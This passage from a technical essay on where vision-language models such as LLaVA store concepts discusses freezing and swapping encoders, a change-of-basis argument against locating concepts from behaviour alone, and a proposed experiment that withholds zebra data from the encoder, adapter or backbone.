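Freezing a part shows that any new ability came from a change somewhere else, as when adapter-only training taught LLaVA the names of flowers. But the adapter may only have connected abilities that the frozen parts already had, so it would be a false positive to conclude that it stores everything the task needs. One control is to train the same adapter with an encoder with random weights. If the model still learns to name flowers it hasn't seen before, the original encoder contributed little beyond its basic design.

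Swapping an encoder or backbone shows whether the replacement can do the same job. If the model fails after the swap, the cause may be that the old adapter doesn't fit the new part. Researchers should train a new adapter for every combination, with the same data and number of steps. They should also try a more flexible adapter, because an overly simple one could make a good encoder appear to lack the concept. Even then, researchers can't tell from a weaker result which difference between the two encoders caused it.

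### Why behaviour alone cannot locate a concept

Suppose an encoder has only two output units and gives (2, 1) for a horse and (1, 2) for a zebra. The adapter passes both vectors on unchanged. The first unit's value is higher for horses, so one might call it a horse neuron.

Now multiply the encoder's output by a matrix $M$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

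The first unit is now 3 for both animals, so it no longer separates them. If the adapter applies the inverse of $M$, which subtracts the second number from the first, it recovers (2, 1) and (1, 2). The backbone then receives the same input as before and the model gives the same answer to every question, so no test of its answers can show which version of the encoder it contains.

This works for any invertible matrix. If $E(x)$ is the encoder's output for an image $x$ and $W$ is the first matrix in the adapter, then

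$$W\,E(x) = (W M^{-1})\,(M\,E(x))$$

The change can even shift translation into the backbone's coordinates from the adapter to the encoder. If the adapter is a single invertible matrix $W$, one can choose $M = W$. The encoder's output is then already in the backbone's coordinates, and the adapter passes it on unchanged. The two models behave identically, but the adapter translates only in the original.

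A linear probe can separate horses from zebras both before and after the change, because its weights can adjust to the new coordinates. The weights (1, -1) give horses a score of 1 and zebras a score of -1 on the original vectors, and (1, -2) gives the same scores on the new ones. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the encoder distinguishes the animals at all than whether a particular output unit does.

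Deeper in the model, nonlinear functions limit this argument because they act on each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is roughly what GELU does, turns (1, -2) into (1, 0), and multiplying by $M$ leaves that unchanged. If one multiplies by $M$ first, (1, -2) becomes (-1, -2), which the function turns into (0, 0). The order matters, so one can't generally insert $M$ before the function and undo it afterwards.

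A neuron inside a feed-forward block is therefore more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and it can be meaningful to say that it responds to horses. But we still can't locate that neuron from the model's behaviour, because reordering the neurons in a block, along with their input and output weights, doesn't change any answer. Two models with quite different internal steps can also give the same answers.

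### Withholding a concept from one part

A more decisive experiment would control what each part could learn. Researchers could train four versions of the same model. One would have zebras removed from the encoder's training images and captions, one from the adapter's training data, and one from the backbone's training text. The fourth would be trained with all the zebra data included. The encoder and backbone would stay frozen while the adapter trained, so they couldn't learn about zebras at that stage.

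All four versions would then take three tests. For recognition, they would see two animals side by side and decide whether they belonged to the same species, with okapis and ponies among the alternatives. For naming, they would answer "What animal is this?" For factual recall, they would say where a pictured animal lives in the wild. Probes on the encoder's output would show whether it still separated zebras from similar animals. The three candidate answers predict different results:

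| Main location of the concept | No zebras for the encoder | No zebras for the adapter | No zebras for the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | All three abilities fail | Recognition survives; a few labelled examples restore naming and recall | Recognition survives; the adapter can still teach the name, but the facts are missing |
| Adapter | All three largely survive, because captions teach the adapter to combine stripes with a horse's shape | Naming and recall fail, although a probe finds zebras in the encoder | Recognition survives; naming and recall fail because the adapter has no known word to aim for |
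| Backbone | All three largely survive, because general features are enough | All three survive, because the backbone matches these features to what it has read | All three fail, although a probe finds zebras in the encoder |

The most informative result would be which version loses the ability to name zebras. Factual recall without zebra text is less useful, since it should fail whichever of the three answers is correct. If each part stores a different aspect of the concept, the first version might fail mainly at recognition, the second at naming and the third at recall.

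The experiment would also need controls. The full version should pass all three tests, and the backbone trained without zebra text should fail written questions about zebras. Filtering out texts that contain the word "zebra" wouldn't be enough, because a text could describe a striped African horse without naming it. Researchers should also withhold a similar amount of data about another animal, such as giraffes, and repeat the procedure with several concepts and several random starting points.

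Withholding a concept from one part's training doesn't require guessing which neurons matter, as an edit or ablation does. The change-of-basis argument doesn't undermine this test either, because no invertible matrix can create a distinction that the encoder never learned. If withholding zebras from one part removes an ability that the controls retain, that part's weights would normally store something necessary for that ability.

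It's unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment, but several studies resemble parts of it. Wen and colleagues withheld facts from one kind of input, but they trained a model whose parts were already joined, so their results don't isolate each part's contribution. Their use of invented people suggests an easier version, in which researchers add an invented animal to the training data of two parts and leave it out of the third. For the encoder, *MemLeak* (2026) describes SALMUBench, a benchmark that uses CLIP models trained from scratch to measure how well they forget particular associations. Training from scratch gives researchers the control over training data that the full experiment would need.

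LLaVA has trouble naming ImageNet classes that its image-training data rarely mentioned. This comes close to the second version, but nobody deliberately removed those names, and the backbone's training text may have lacked them too.
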